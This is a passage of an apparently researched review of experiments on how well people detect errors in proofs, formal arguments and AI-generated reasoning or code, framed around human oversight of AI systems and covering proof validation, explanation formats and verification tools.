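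Participants seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. When there were no sources, they rated the quality of Theta's justifications at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After wrong answers without sources, they wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time when there was no explanation and 27.6% of the time when there was one.

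Sources lowered the false acceptance rate, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When participants opened a link under a wrong answer, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of the sources AI systems give.

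Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted the answer they were meant to support, which is the closest the experiment came to testing whether participants catch errors. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Participants still accepted these self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions seem to have helped, but only three questions were involved, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. An assertion comparing 213/430 with 2/3 would have exposed the Brazil error every time, provided that somebody thought to write it.

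The layout of an answer can also mislead people. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Some of them took the step-by-step form of its answers to mathematics questions as a sign that ChatGPT was showing how it had reached those answers.

These experiments measure trust and agreement and don't repeat the before-and-after ratings of 2002. The 2026 essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* conjectures that illusions of deep understanding will grow as outside information becomes easier to get, partly because people may believe they know whatever they can get from a search engine or an AI. A direct test could have people read a chatbot's explanation and rate their understanding, then write their own explanation without it and rate their understanding again.

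### An equation that meant nothing

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether mathematical notation impresses people who cannot evaluate it. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people there were too in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports.

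Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a prison record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. It said that a mathematical model had been developed "to describe sequential effects" and gave an equation. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100, and Eriksson subtracted the unaltered abstract's rating from that of the one with the equation.

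| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The equation's overall advantage was statistically significant but small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect. In Eriksson's data, the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

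The result for medicine is unclear. Eriksson lists it in his abstract among the fields that showed no effect, but says in his discussion that the bias appeared only outside mathematics, science and technology. With only sixteen readers in medicine, the 95% confidence interval calculated from his figures runs from about −5.5 to +11.5, which is consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as the one in the humanities.

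We also don't know whether mathematical training made the difference. Eriksson did not test this, and people with science degrees may differ from others in many ways. He cites a similar finding from Weisberg and colleagues, who in 2008 added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the additions, but neuroscientists found them equally or less satisfying.

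Readers with scientific degrees neither rewarded nor penalised the equation. Their average of −1.3 is too close to zero to count as a difference. Eriksson argues that unintelligible material ought to lower a reader's opinion of the work, and by that standard even these readers were too lenient. But one odd sentence in a sound abstract is a small fault, and he had asked them to judge overall quality, not to list mistakes.

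A proof assistant would have rejected Eriksson's equation because its symbols were undefined. His readers didn't have that help, and neither does anyone reading a formal-looking argument that no program has checked.

### Overseers with and without training

Overseers without mathematical training are likely to be vulnerable to both formal and informal arguments. Fluent prose makes them more willing to accept an answer and less likely to ask about it, and symbols they can't read may raise their opinion of the work. If they ask an AI system for a formal argument and read it unaided, they will probably accept more arguments, both right and wrong. Even with a mechanical check, they would still have to read the formal statement. In the shop price example, the useless version about *some* price would look as impressive to them as the one about every price.

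Training should make people much less impressed by notation, but it may protect them less against fluent prose. Gaviria and Corredor describe a finding by Fisher and Keil that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics. A mathematician overseeing an AI system may therefore be more easily misled by a well-written English summary than by the formula beside it. Her training protects her only if she reads the formula instead of relying on the summary.

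## How well students and mathematicians find errors in written proofs

Ordinary mathematical proofs lie between everyday prose and formal derivations. Their terms have exact definitions and much of the text is algebra, but the reader still has to fill in gaps. Researchers in mathematics education have tested how well people judge whether such proofs are correct, a task they call validation.

### Eight students and four arguments

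Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students read four arguments for the same true theorem, that if the square of a positive whole number *n* is a multiple of 3, then *n* is too. Earlier students had written all four for a take-home test, and only one was a proof. Another split the numbers into odd and even, which doesn't help, and contained several algebraic mistakes. A third went directly from "3 divides *n*²" to "3 divides *n*", which is the theorem itself. The last in effect started with *n* as a multiple of 3 and showed that *n*² was one too, which is the converse.

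| | First verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, of 32 | 15 | 26 |
| Right argument accepted, of 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong arguments accepted, of 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong arguments rejected, of 24 | 10 | 18 |

Selden and Selden conclude from the first verdicts that the students would probably have done about as well by chance on a test. That may be a little harsh, because the students were unsure in nine of the 32 cases, and 15 of their 23 definite verdicts were correct.

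By the end of the interview, when the students could no longer answer "unsure", they were right 81% of the time. The false acceptance rate improved much less, from 33% to 25%. Most of the extra rejections correspond to the six "unsure" verdicts on wrong arguments, which the students had to change.

The interviewer, who also taught the course, answered general questions about proofs and kept the students thinking, but never said whether an argument was correct. One student read the converse argument aloud and thought it was a proof. After the interviewer asked her a few questions about it, she thought silently for 30 seconds and said it wasn't a proof, because it had shown that the wrong number was a multiple of 3. The students also reread the arguments and saw all four together, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the questions contributed.

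Most of the errors students found were small and local. One line of the odd-and-even argument contains four mistakes, but nothing depends on it, since the next sentence only repeats an assumption. Most students spent a long time trying to decipher that line and didn't seem to notice that it was irrelevant. Only two students saw that the last argument proved the converse of the theorem, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves before reading any of the arguments. Another student said she liked that last argument and could "see it better than the rest".

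They said they read proofs step by step and checked that everything had support. Several said they would try an example, but few did.

Weber (2008) describes an earlier experiment in which 13 students read a flawed proof in real analysis (the theory behind calculus). Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate reason.

### A flawed proof to try

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tested a larger group in 2012. One of their arguments convinced 8 of 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. It concerns primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13, 17 and 29. The theorem is that there are infinitely many of them, which is true, but one line of the argument below is false. (The wording here is slightly simplified.)

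1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
2. List them all as *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ.
3. Multiply them together, add 4, and call the result *a*.
4. Then *a* leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
5. Any number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1.
6. Each prime on the list divides the product *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ but does not divide 4.
7. So no prime on the list divides *a*.
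8. So *a* leaves remainder 1 but has no prime factor that does.
9. This contradicts line 5, so the supposition was wrong.

Lines 1 to 3 state an assumption, write out a list and define a number, and they contain no errors. Line 4 is correct because a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. Lines 6 and 7 are correct because a prime that divided both *a* and the product would also divide their difference, 4, and no odd prime divides 4. Line 8 follows from lines 4 and 7, since the list is assumed to be complete.

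The false line is line 5. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The line can also fail for numbers that the argument constructs. If the list were 5 and 13, *a* would be 69, which is 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3.

Line 5 is easy to believe because a very similar sentence is true. A number that leaves remainder 3 must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, because a product of primes that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. A standard proof about the other family of odd primes uses this fact, so someone who half remembers that proof may find line 5 familiar. The line also contains no algebra, so a reader who checks only the calculations will miss the error.

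Trying examples would expose the error quickly. The numbers above 1 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 are 5, 9, 13 and so on, and 9 is a counterexample. A proof assistant would also reject line 5, but a Lean proof that reached the theorem in a different way would not reveal the error.

### What mathematicians do differently

Inglis and Alcock gave six arguments to the 18 students and to 12 research mathematicians from the same university. Selden and Selden had used four of them. The other two were the argument about primes and one from calculus.

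| Argument | Students accepting, of 18 | Mathematicians accepting, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even cases, many mistakes | 9 | 0 |
| Converse | 11 | 0 |
| Primes | 8 | 0 |
| Jump from *n*² to *n* | 4 | 5 |
| The one that Selden and Selden call a proof | 11 | 7 |
| Calculus | 11 | 6 |

The first three arguments contain clear mistakes. Students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases, a false acceptance rate of 52%, while the mathematicians never accepted one. In 61% of cases, the students accepted the argument that Selden and Selden call a proof, so they barely distinguished the correct argument from the incorrect ones.

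The mathematicians did not take significantly longer than the students. A camera under the screen recorded where everyone looked. The students spent 55% of their time on formulae, and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at formulae for about six minutes in total, but the mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contain most of the logic in these proofs.

The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader looked from one line to the line before and then returned, as someone might when working out why the later line follows from the earlier one. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these returns at steps that needed a justification than at steps that didn't, and the students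 made 5.0 more. Six of the eight steps needed a justification, so random glances would also produce some difference, but perhaps not such a large gap between the groups.

Experts don't always know how they read. In Weber's earlier interviews, some mathematicians said they first skimmed a proof for an overview. In the eye-tracking data, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, which is too late for a quick first pass. One told the researchers afterwards that she typically scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed no such scan. These proofs were short, and people may read research papers differently.

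Telling people to look for errors may not change how they read. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to understand one proof and to judge the validity of another. The readers' eye movements were almost the same for both tasks.

### Disagreement among mathematicians

The mathematicians agreed about the three arguments with clear mistakes and split on the other three. Five of the 12 rejected the one that Selden and Selden call a proof. One of them complained that it had most of the ingredients but not in the right order. Another five accepted the argument that jumps from *n*² to *n*. A mathematician can fill that gap with the standard fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors, but this fact doesn't appear in the argument.

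The calculus argument, which split them six to six, is about the integral of 1/*x*. The usual rule for integrating *x*ᵏ gives *x*ᵏ⁺¹/(*k* + 1), which fails when *k* is −1 because it divides by zero. Adjusting the constant of integration gives (*x*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* + 1), which approaches the natural logarithm, ln *x*, as *k* approaches −1. The argument concludes from this that the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* plus a constant, which is correct.

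One mathematician objected that the definitions were unclear, since people often define the logarithm as this integral. Another thought the argument was "probably valid" but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". The argument also assumes, without giving a reason, that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is true in this case but not in general.

A larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), asked 109 research mathematicians whether a calculus argument for the same result was valid. According to Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says?*, 29 judged it valid and 80 invalid, and those who rejected it gave three different reasons. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Participants who rejected it were more confident than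 those who accepted it.

Most who accepted the argument did not change their verdict after reading a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. If they had simply overlooked a mistake, many should have changed their minds. They may instead have thought they could fill the gap. Hanna and Larvor suggest that a printed proof is best read as a set of instructions for building an argument, and that these 29 may have judged that they could follow the instructions successfully. Reluctance to reverse a verdict they had just given could also explain part of the result.

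Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Hanna and Larvor are more cautious, pointing out that nobody knows how carefully the participants read, and that people reading quickly tend to accept an argument whose conclusion they already believe. The proof in the study concerned the integral of 1/*x*, which every mathematician knows. Readers might be just as lenient with an AI system's plausible answer to a hard question.

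Disagreement may be less common for more typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong agreement on those that used standard methods. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might see these differently. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted the computer-assisted argument as a proof and 39% accepted the visual one.

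Knowing where a proof came from can also influence experts. Hanna and Larvor describe an experiment in which half the participants learned that a proof came from a well-known collection of elegant proofs. Pure mathematicians who knew this rated the proof as more beautiful on average than those who didn't, but it made no difference to applied mathematicians. Beauty is more a matter of taste than validity is, so this is only weak evidence that experts would overlook errors in a proof because it came from a famous author or AI system.

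If two mathematicians give opposite verdicts on a proof, a supervisor can't tell from the verdicts alone whether one of them has found an error or just wants more detail. A formal proof omits no steps, so the mathematicians can't disagree about missing ones, but experts still have to check its statement.

### Changing how proofs are written

If readers struggle because proofs leave things out or rely heavily on symbols, a different layout might help. But the evidence on symbols gives little reason to expect that a more formal appearance will make people better readers. Inglis and Alcock cite a 2005 study by Magnus Österholm in which undergraduates understood an introduction to group theory, a branch of algebra, better in words alone than in words and symbols. They also cite work by Healy and Hoyles, who found that school students expected teachers to give algebraic arguments the best marks,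 even when the algebra was nonsense.

University teaching does not necessarily fix this problem. Students in a study by Judith Segal rightly became less willing during their first year to accept a few examples as a proof. But Hodds, Alcock and Inglis report in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* that the students also became more willing to accept arguments that used general notation and looked deductive, whether or not those arguments were valid.

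In 1983 Uri Leron proposed structured proofs, which are arranged in levels. The top level gives the main idea and overall plan, and each lower level justifies the steps above it. A reader can understand the plan before the details, but may have to look elsewhere for the reason behind a claim. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later proposed a stricter version, with numbered steps that each have their own proof, to make false claims harder to prove.

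Evan Fuller and colleagues tested Leron's format against ordinary proofs in 2011. Students who read structured proofs summarised the key ideas better. They did slightly worse on other questions about the proof, but that difference was not statistically significant. Hodds and colleagues, who describe this experiment, call such results underwhelming. A summary of the main idea would be little help with the argument about primes, whose plan is sound apart from one false sentence. The experiment measured understanding, so it did not show whether a stricter layout like Lamport's would help people find that sentence.

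Adding explanation to a proof can reduce how much students retain. Lara Alcock and a colleague built "e-Proofs", which highlight parts of a proof on successive slides while a recorded voice explains them. Students who used an e-Proof retained less than students who spent the same time reading the plain text. The researchers suspected that the recording meant students did not need to work out explanations themselves.

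Inglis and Alcock foresee a similar problem with writing out every justification. A reader who doesn't have to infer a missing reason can concentrate on checking the stated one, but may also pay less attention. Inglis and Alcock expect the best level of detail to depend on the reader. A fully formal proof has the most detail possible, which suits a machine, but people may read it less attentively.

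### Training the reader

Self-explanation training leaves the proof unchanged. The version that Hodds and colleagues tested teaches readers to identify the key idea in a line and then explain the line using earlier parts of the proof or what they already know. It includes a worked example and a practice proof, and takes 15 to 20 minutes.

In the first of three experiments, 76 undergraduates either had this training or read about the history of right-angled triangles. All then studied a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and took a test on it. The proof is a correct argument similar to the flawed one above. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2. The effect size was 0.95, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average trained student would have outscored about 83% of the untrained ones.

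When asked to comment on each line, trained students gave an average of 6.0 explanations based on definitions or theorems that the proof didn't state, compared with 3.2 for the other group. They were also less likely to say merely that a line made sense. The advantage remained after Hodds and colleagues adjusted for how long each student had studied the proof. Unlike Newall's stepwise prompt, the training seems to improve how people read, not just make them read for longer.

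The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. Students who had received the training looked back and forth between lines more than the comparison group did, as mathematicians do. They also scored higher on the test, with 7.56 out of 10 compared to 5.56.

In the third, 107 first-year students worked from a booklet during an ordinary calculus lecture. The effect size was smaller, at 0.41 straight afterwards and 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later. At 0.41, the average trained student would do better than about 66% of the untrained ones. This result is probably a better guide to what a short course could do for people checking AI output, since they would work without a researcher beside them. It is also not far from results in other subjects. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports a review of 64 studies in which prompting students to explain material to themselves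 had an average effect size of 0.55.

All three experiments by Hodds and colleagues tested how well students understood proofs, and none asked them to find a mistake. Hodds and colleagues suggest that students miss logical errors largely because they don't read thoroughly enough, and that most could do better. If so, trained readers should also reject more bad arguments, because someone who has to explain why line 5 is true has a good chance of discovering that it isn't. But a reader can also invent a convincing reason for a false line, particularly one that resembles a true statement. An experiment could test which happens more often by giving trained and untrained readers the argument about primes and equal time to name the faulty line.

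## Experiments that show the same AI reasoning in different formats

To learn how an argument's format affects its readers, an experimenter has to present the same argument, with the same mistakes, in different formats and count the mistakes readers catch in each. Several recent experiments come close to this with reasoning written by AI systems.

### Four versions of a word problem

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had American undergraduates check solutions to word problems meant for schoolchildren. Each student saw ten solutions, all in one of four formats assigned at random:

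- Plain prose gave the steps as ordinary text.
- Interactive prose gave the steps one at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- Interactive pseudo-code, which resembles a program but need not run, gave each step as a line with a comment, next to a list of the variables and their current values.
- An interactive graph drew the quantities as boxes and joined them with arrows for the operations.

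The three interactive formats also showed the question and a summary of its key numbers in a side panel, and gave each quantity its own colour. A language model produced all four versions from one tagged copy of the solution, so their content was the same.

The solutions came from a pool of 450 wrong and 50 right ones, each four to seven steps long. Every student got one right solution and nine wrong ones, each with a different type of planted error: a slip in calculation, a miscount, a wrong number taken from the question, a contradiction, a missing step, an invented fact, a bad unit conversion, a wrong operator or a wrong formula. Students judged each solution right or wrong and had to name the faulty step in any they judged wrong.

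One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 50. With an invented unit error, a solution in pseudo-code could look like this:

```
width_in  = 10 * 6                 # 60
length_in = 20 * 6                 # 120
width_ft  = width_in / 10          # 6
length_ft = length_in / 10         # 12
area      = width_ft * length_ft   # 72
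```

The mistake is the 10 in the third and fourth lines, which should be 12. It might be easier to notice in prose that stated that a foot has 10 inches. A computer that ran these lines would return 72 without reporting an error. No computer ran anything in the experiment, so the results apply only to reading.

Zhou and colleagues dropped four students whose times suggested guessing or distraction, which left 125.

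| | Plain prose | Interactive prose | Interactive pseudo-code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |
| Faulty steps located per hour | 33 | 43 | 43 | 48 |

The last row is calculated from the two rows above it. The calculation assumes that the location figures are shares of all wrong solutions, which made up nine in ten solutions.

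People did significantly better on verdicts and location with each interactive format than with plain prose, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. No two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, location and time. Three measures would almost never give the same value, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. The pairwise tests don't have this problem.

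### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

A student who marked every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, above the average in all four groups. A format could therefore have raised the score just by making students more suspicious.

This cannot be the whole explanation for the graph's effect. Given their score, students with plain prose could have caught at most 81.7% of the wrong solutions, and only if they had rejected every right one. Students with the graph must have caught at least 84.0%, even if they accepted every right solution. The location scores are also hard to raise through suspicion, because a student who rejects every solution still has to pick out the faulty step from among four to seven.

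The experiment gives much less evidence about false alarms, where a reader rejects a right solution. If the groups were equal in size, about 31 students used each format, and each saw one right solution. If six of the 31 rejected it, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate would run from about 9% to 36%. That is too wide to show whether a format helps students tell right solutions from wrong ones or makes them reject more of both.

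An appendix compares the formats separately for each type of error. The interactive formats scored higher for most types, but none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit generalises across types of error, but each comparison again rests on about 31 verdicts per format, which is too few to support that conclusion. Even a gap as large as the overall one between plain prose and the graph would usually not be significant in a sample of that size. Pseudo-code might help a great deal with wrong operators and not at all with missing steps, and this experiment would probably not have detected that difference.

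### Code or interactivity

In the table, code beats prose by nine percentage points, but this difference mixes the effect of code with the effects of buttons, colours and a summary of the question. Plain prose was the only static format, and students who read it had none of these aids.

The fairer comparison is between the pseudo-code and the interactive prose. Students gave correct verdicts 82.5% of the time with pseudo-code and 80.6% with interactive prose, and they located the faulty step 80.1% and 79.3% of the time. They located the same number of faulty steps per hour in both formats. If the groups were equal in size, the gap in correct verdicts is about six out of 310. The margin of error on that gap is at least plus or minus six percentage points, so the data are consistent with pseudo-code being eight points better than interactive prose or four points worse.

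Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of notation, since only the pseudo-code had a running list of variables and only the prose appeared one step at a time. Adding static pseudo-code to the experiment would have helped. Studies that compare formula, text and tree versions of logical specifications come closer.

Interactive prose accounts for 7.1 of the nine points, so someone designing a checking tool could get most of the measured gain while keeping the explanation in prose. A summary of the numbers in the question should make a wrongly copied number easy to spot, for instance, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the aids separately, so we don't know which one produced the gain. Students did rate the aids. When asked whether showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer, 97% of those with the graph gave a neutral or positive answer, as did 82% of those with interactive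 prose and 57% of those with pseudo-code.

These students had all taken mathematics beyond high school and could have solved the problems themselves. A supervisor who can't solve the problems has one fewer way to notice an error, and the format might matter more or less to them.

### More structure, still in prose

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) measured false alarms as well as missed errors. It compared six text formats, none of them code, using GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. Each of 50 people recruited in university classes looked for errors in the solution to one problem, shown in all six formats in random order. Some versions contained a planted error.

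| Format | Faulty step located | False alarms | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prose | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subquestions answered in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One solution, with the level of agreement among five | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

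Ordinary steps did best on both measures. The subquestion format is especially relevant to oversight because debate protocols also split a claim into smaller ones. With subquestions, participants located nearly as many faults as with ordinary steps, but raised false alarms almost three times as often. If ten of 100 arguments were wrong, these rates would mean about 19 false alarms with subquestions and seven with ordinary steps. Participants chose subquestions most often as the best format for locating errors.

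These percentages come from at most 50 verdicts per format, divided between right and wrong versions, so the difference in false alarms is probably only about three verdicts. For the factual problems, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subquestions and the templates, which may partly explain why the templates did so badly. Everyone also saw one problem six times, so a reader could catch an error by noticing that two versions disagreed, which a supervisor with a single argument can't do.

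Still, the experiment suggests that dividing an argument into labelled parts may not be enough to make it easier to check. Plans and templates were far worse than ordinary steps at exposing faults, even though plans were the most popular format.

### Graphs of support and objection

An argument map is a diagram in which arrows show which statements support or oppose which others. It makes the links explicit, as a formal argument does, but keeps the statements in everyday language. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that draws an AI model's reasoning as such a map. Each box contains a few words, and readers can hover over it to see the full sentence. They can also expand or collapse the branches.

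The comparison text had the same content as the map and used headings and bullet points, which made it a stronger baseline than unformatted prose. The 204 online participants worked on either verbal logic puzzles or picture puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern. On each of 15 puzzles, they first answered alone, then read the model's reasoning as text or as a map, and then gave a final answer. For five of the puzzles, the model's reasoning supported a wrong answer.

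On the verbal puzzles, people with the map followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often. The gap was 19.9 points on the hard puzzles and absent on the easy ones. After seeing wrong reasoning, people with the map also switched to the correct answer 12.7 points more often. But their overall rate of accepting good reasoning and rejecting bad reasoning did not rise significantly, even on the hard puzzles, where it was 5.7 points higher. Most of the reasoning they saw was right, so any gain on the wrong cases had less effect on the overall rate.

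People with the map did worse on the picture puzzles. They rejected correct reasoning 18.6 points more often and recovered from wrong reasoning 23.3 points less often. They also spent less time on each puzzle, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that a map of logical links suits logic puzzles, but that picture puzzles require people to hold the picture in mind and translate it into statements.

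The map had the same interactive features, hovering and collapsing branches, in both kinds of puzzle, but it helped with verbal puzzles and hurt with the other kind. These features therefore don't improve checking by themselves, although they may have contributed to the gains on verbal puzzles.

People again preferred the format that served them less well, so a supervisor who chose a format by staff preference would have chosen wrongly for both kinds of puzzle. They found the map less satisfying and more demanding than text for verbal puzzles, but more satisfying and helpful for picture puzzles. The map's benefit on verbal puzzles also seemed concentrated among people who say they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who scored below the middle on a scale of this enjoyment showed no reliable difference between map and text.

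### Why raw reasoning is hard to check

Real chains of thought can be much longer than the solutions in these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) used an online survey to ask nine experienced users of reasoning models to diagnose a flawed chain of thought. The users complained of length and repetition. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to premises because the model corrected itself, branched or went back to change an earlier step. Some could check a claim only by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

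In one later test case, a model had to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977. It first gave the statistics and said it wasn't sure of them. In later steps, it treated the same numbers as established facts, though nothing had confirmed them. Someone who read only the end of the chain would see no sign of the doubt.

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that adds automated checks. A language model splits the reasoning chain into sentences and identifies the earlier sentences each one depends on. The tool looks up factual claims on the web. It translates logical steps into formulas and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Diagrams then mark the suspicious steps and everything that depends on them.

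On 13 chains that people had annotated, the tool found on average 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. When simply asked to judge each sentence, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Some of the tool's false alarms occur because a mistaken flag on an early step spreads to later ones. Others may occur because the solver rejects any step with an unstated assumption, even one that a sensible reader would accept.

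Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. But nobody diagnosed the same chains from plain text for comparison, and the other experiments give good reason not to treat a high rating as evidence of accuracy.

### Reading about code instead of reading it

Many people who use AI-written programs can't read code, so they rely on descriptions of it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave such descriptions to ten marketing and sales professionals. An AI system had analysed 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional television company, and participants saw a description of its methods and results but not the code. The researchers had corrected each description to match the code.

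They also took several steps to make the readers critical. They put a highlighted warning on every task that the AI's work often had mistakes, offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay, and had everyone first restate the AI's methods in their own words.

The ten participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but they found no flaw consistently, and each missed some that could lead to bad decisions. One analysis was supposed to choose the spending and prices that would maximise sales, but it considered only values within the company's past range. Nobody objected, although spending more than before is an obvious option. Participants were better at noticing bad logic than omissions. One participant also criticised a sound choice, arguing that a model should be tested on more data than it is trained on.

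Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 people and new AI responses, divided into clear steps. Some responses also gave two alternatives to what the AI had done at each step. The steps made a substantial difference to the detection of only one flaw. The AI had been asked what would happen to sales for prices between $800 and $1,200, but it had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine readers noticed this when the text had steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey. If the format made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven.

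With the alternatives added, only four of nine readers noticed. On four of the other tasks, however, readers who saw alternatives found the most flaws, and these flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Some readers may think harder because of the extra text, while others may tire.

### English generated from code by fixed rules

The descriptions in that study were ordinary prose. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate Python programs into a restricted English with an exact grammar. A typical line reads "Normalize input_values with scale = 2.0 then return to normalized". The text reads like informal prose, but it is largely a formal language by the definition used here. Fixed rules do most of the translation, so every condition and loop in the program has a counterpart in the text. A language model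 translates only the pieces that the rules can't make readable, such as calls to library functions.

Yuan and colleagues collected bugs from two models' attempts at 148 difficult programming tasks. Two experienced programmers judged whether each bug was visible in the English version. They could see 156 of 191 bugs (82%) from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 (83%) from Claude Opus 4.7. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible choice that the user might not want, such as dropping records the user expected to keep.

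The remaining 35 and 34 bugs mostly involved details of Python. A program may call the wrong library function, misuse an argument or fail to account for a side effect. The English text can name the function and its inputs, but a reader has to know the library to see that the call is wrong. Yuan and colleagues leave these cases to automated checks.

These percentages are closer to an upper limit on detection than to an actual detection rate. The two programmers had the failing tests and error messages, so they knew that there was a bug and roughly where it was. Virk and Liu's readers had faithful descriptions too, and they still overlooked plainly visible flaws. A description has to include the information a reader needs, but the reader may still not notice it.

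The full system therefore points to suspicious lines, much as a critic does in a debate. A language model compares the request with the English text and asks the user about apparent mismatches. Another step uses the answers to rewrite the code, and a program then searches for inputs that violate any conditions the user has approved. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per general programming task and 86 per complex finance task. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so most were useful, but answering 86 questions takes a lot of attention.

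The system's largest reported gains came in experiments with simulated users, where the share of programs passing their tests rose from between 28.7% and 73.2% to between 65.4% and 93.5%. The simulated users were language models that could consult the correct program, which a real supervisor doesn't have. The study with real users had eight participants, half of them experienced programmers, and eight tasks that the original code had failed. Each participant tried the system and three other methods, using each method on two tasks. The other methods were answering questions before the AI wrote any code, editing ordinary comments, and accepting or rejecting test cases.

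The restricted English slowed people down on short programs. On longer ones, it led to more correct programs than the faster methods did and took less time than methods with similar results. Participants also rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code. With 16 attempts per method, these results are preliminary. An AI rewrote each program before it was scored, so the scores don't show how many errors participants caught themselves. None of the four methods had users read the Python directly, so it's unclear whether the experienced programmers would have done better with the code than with the English.

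## How well people read logical specifications and assertions

A specification describes in a formal language what a program or robot must do. It is usually much shorter than the program, so a person could read only the specification and let a machine check the program against it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that turning users' informal wishes into checkable specifications will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or merely more abundant. Lahiri also calls validating the specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether one is right.

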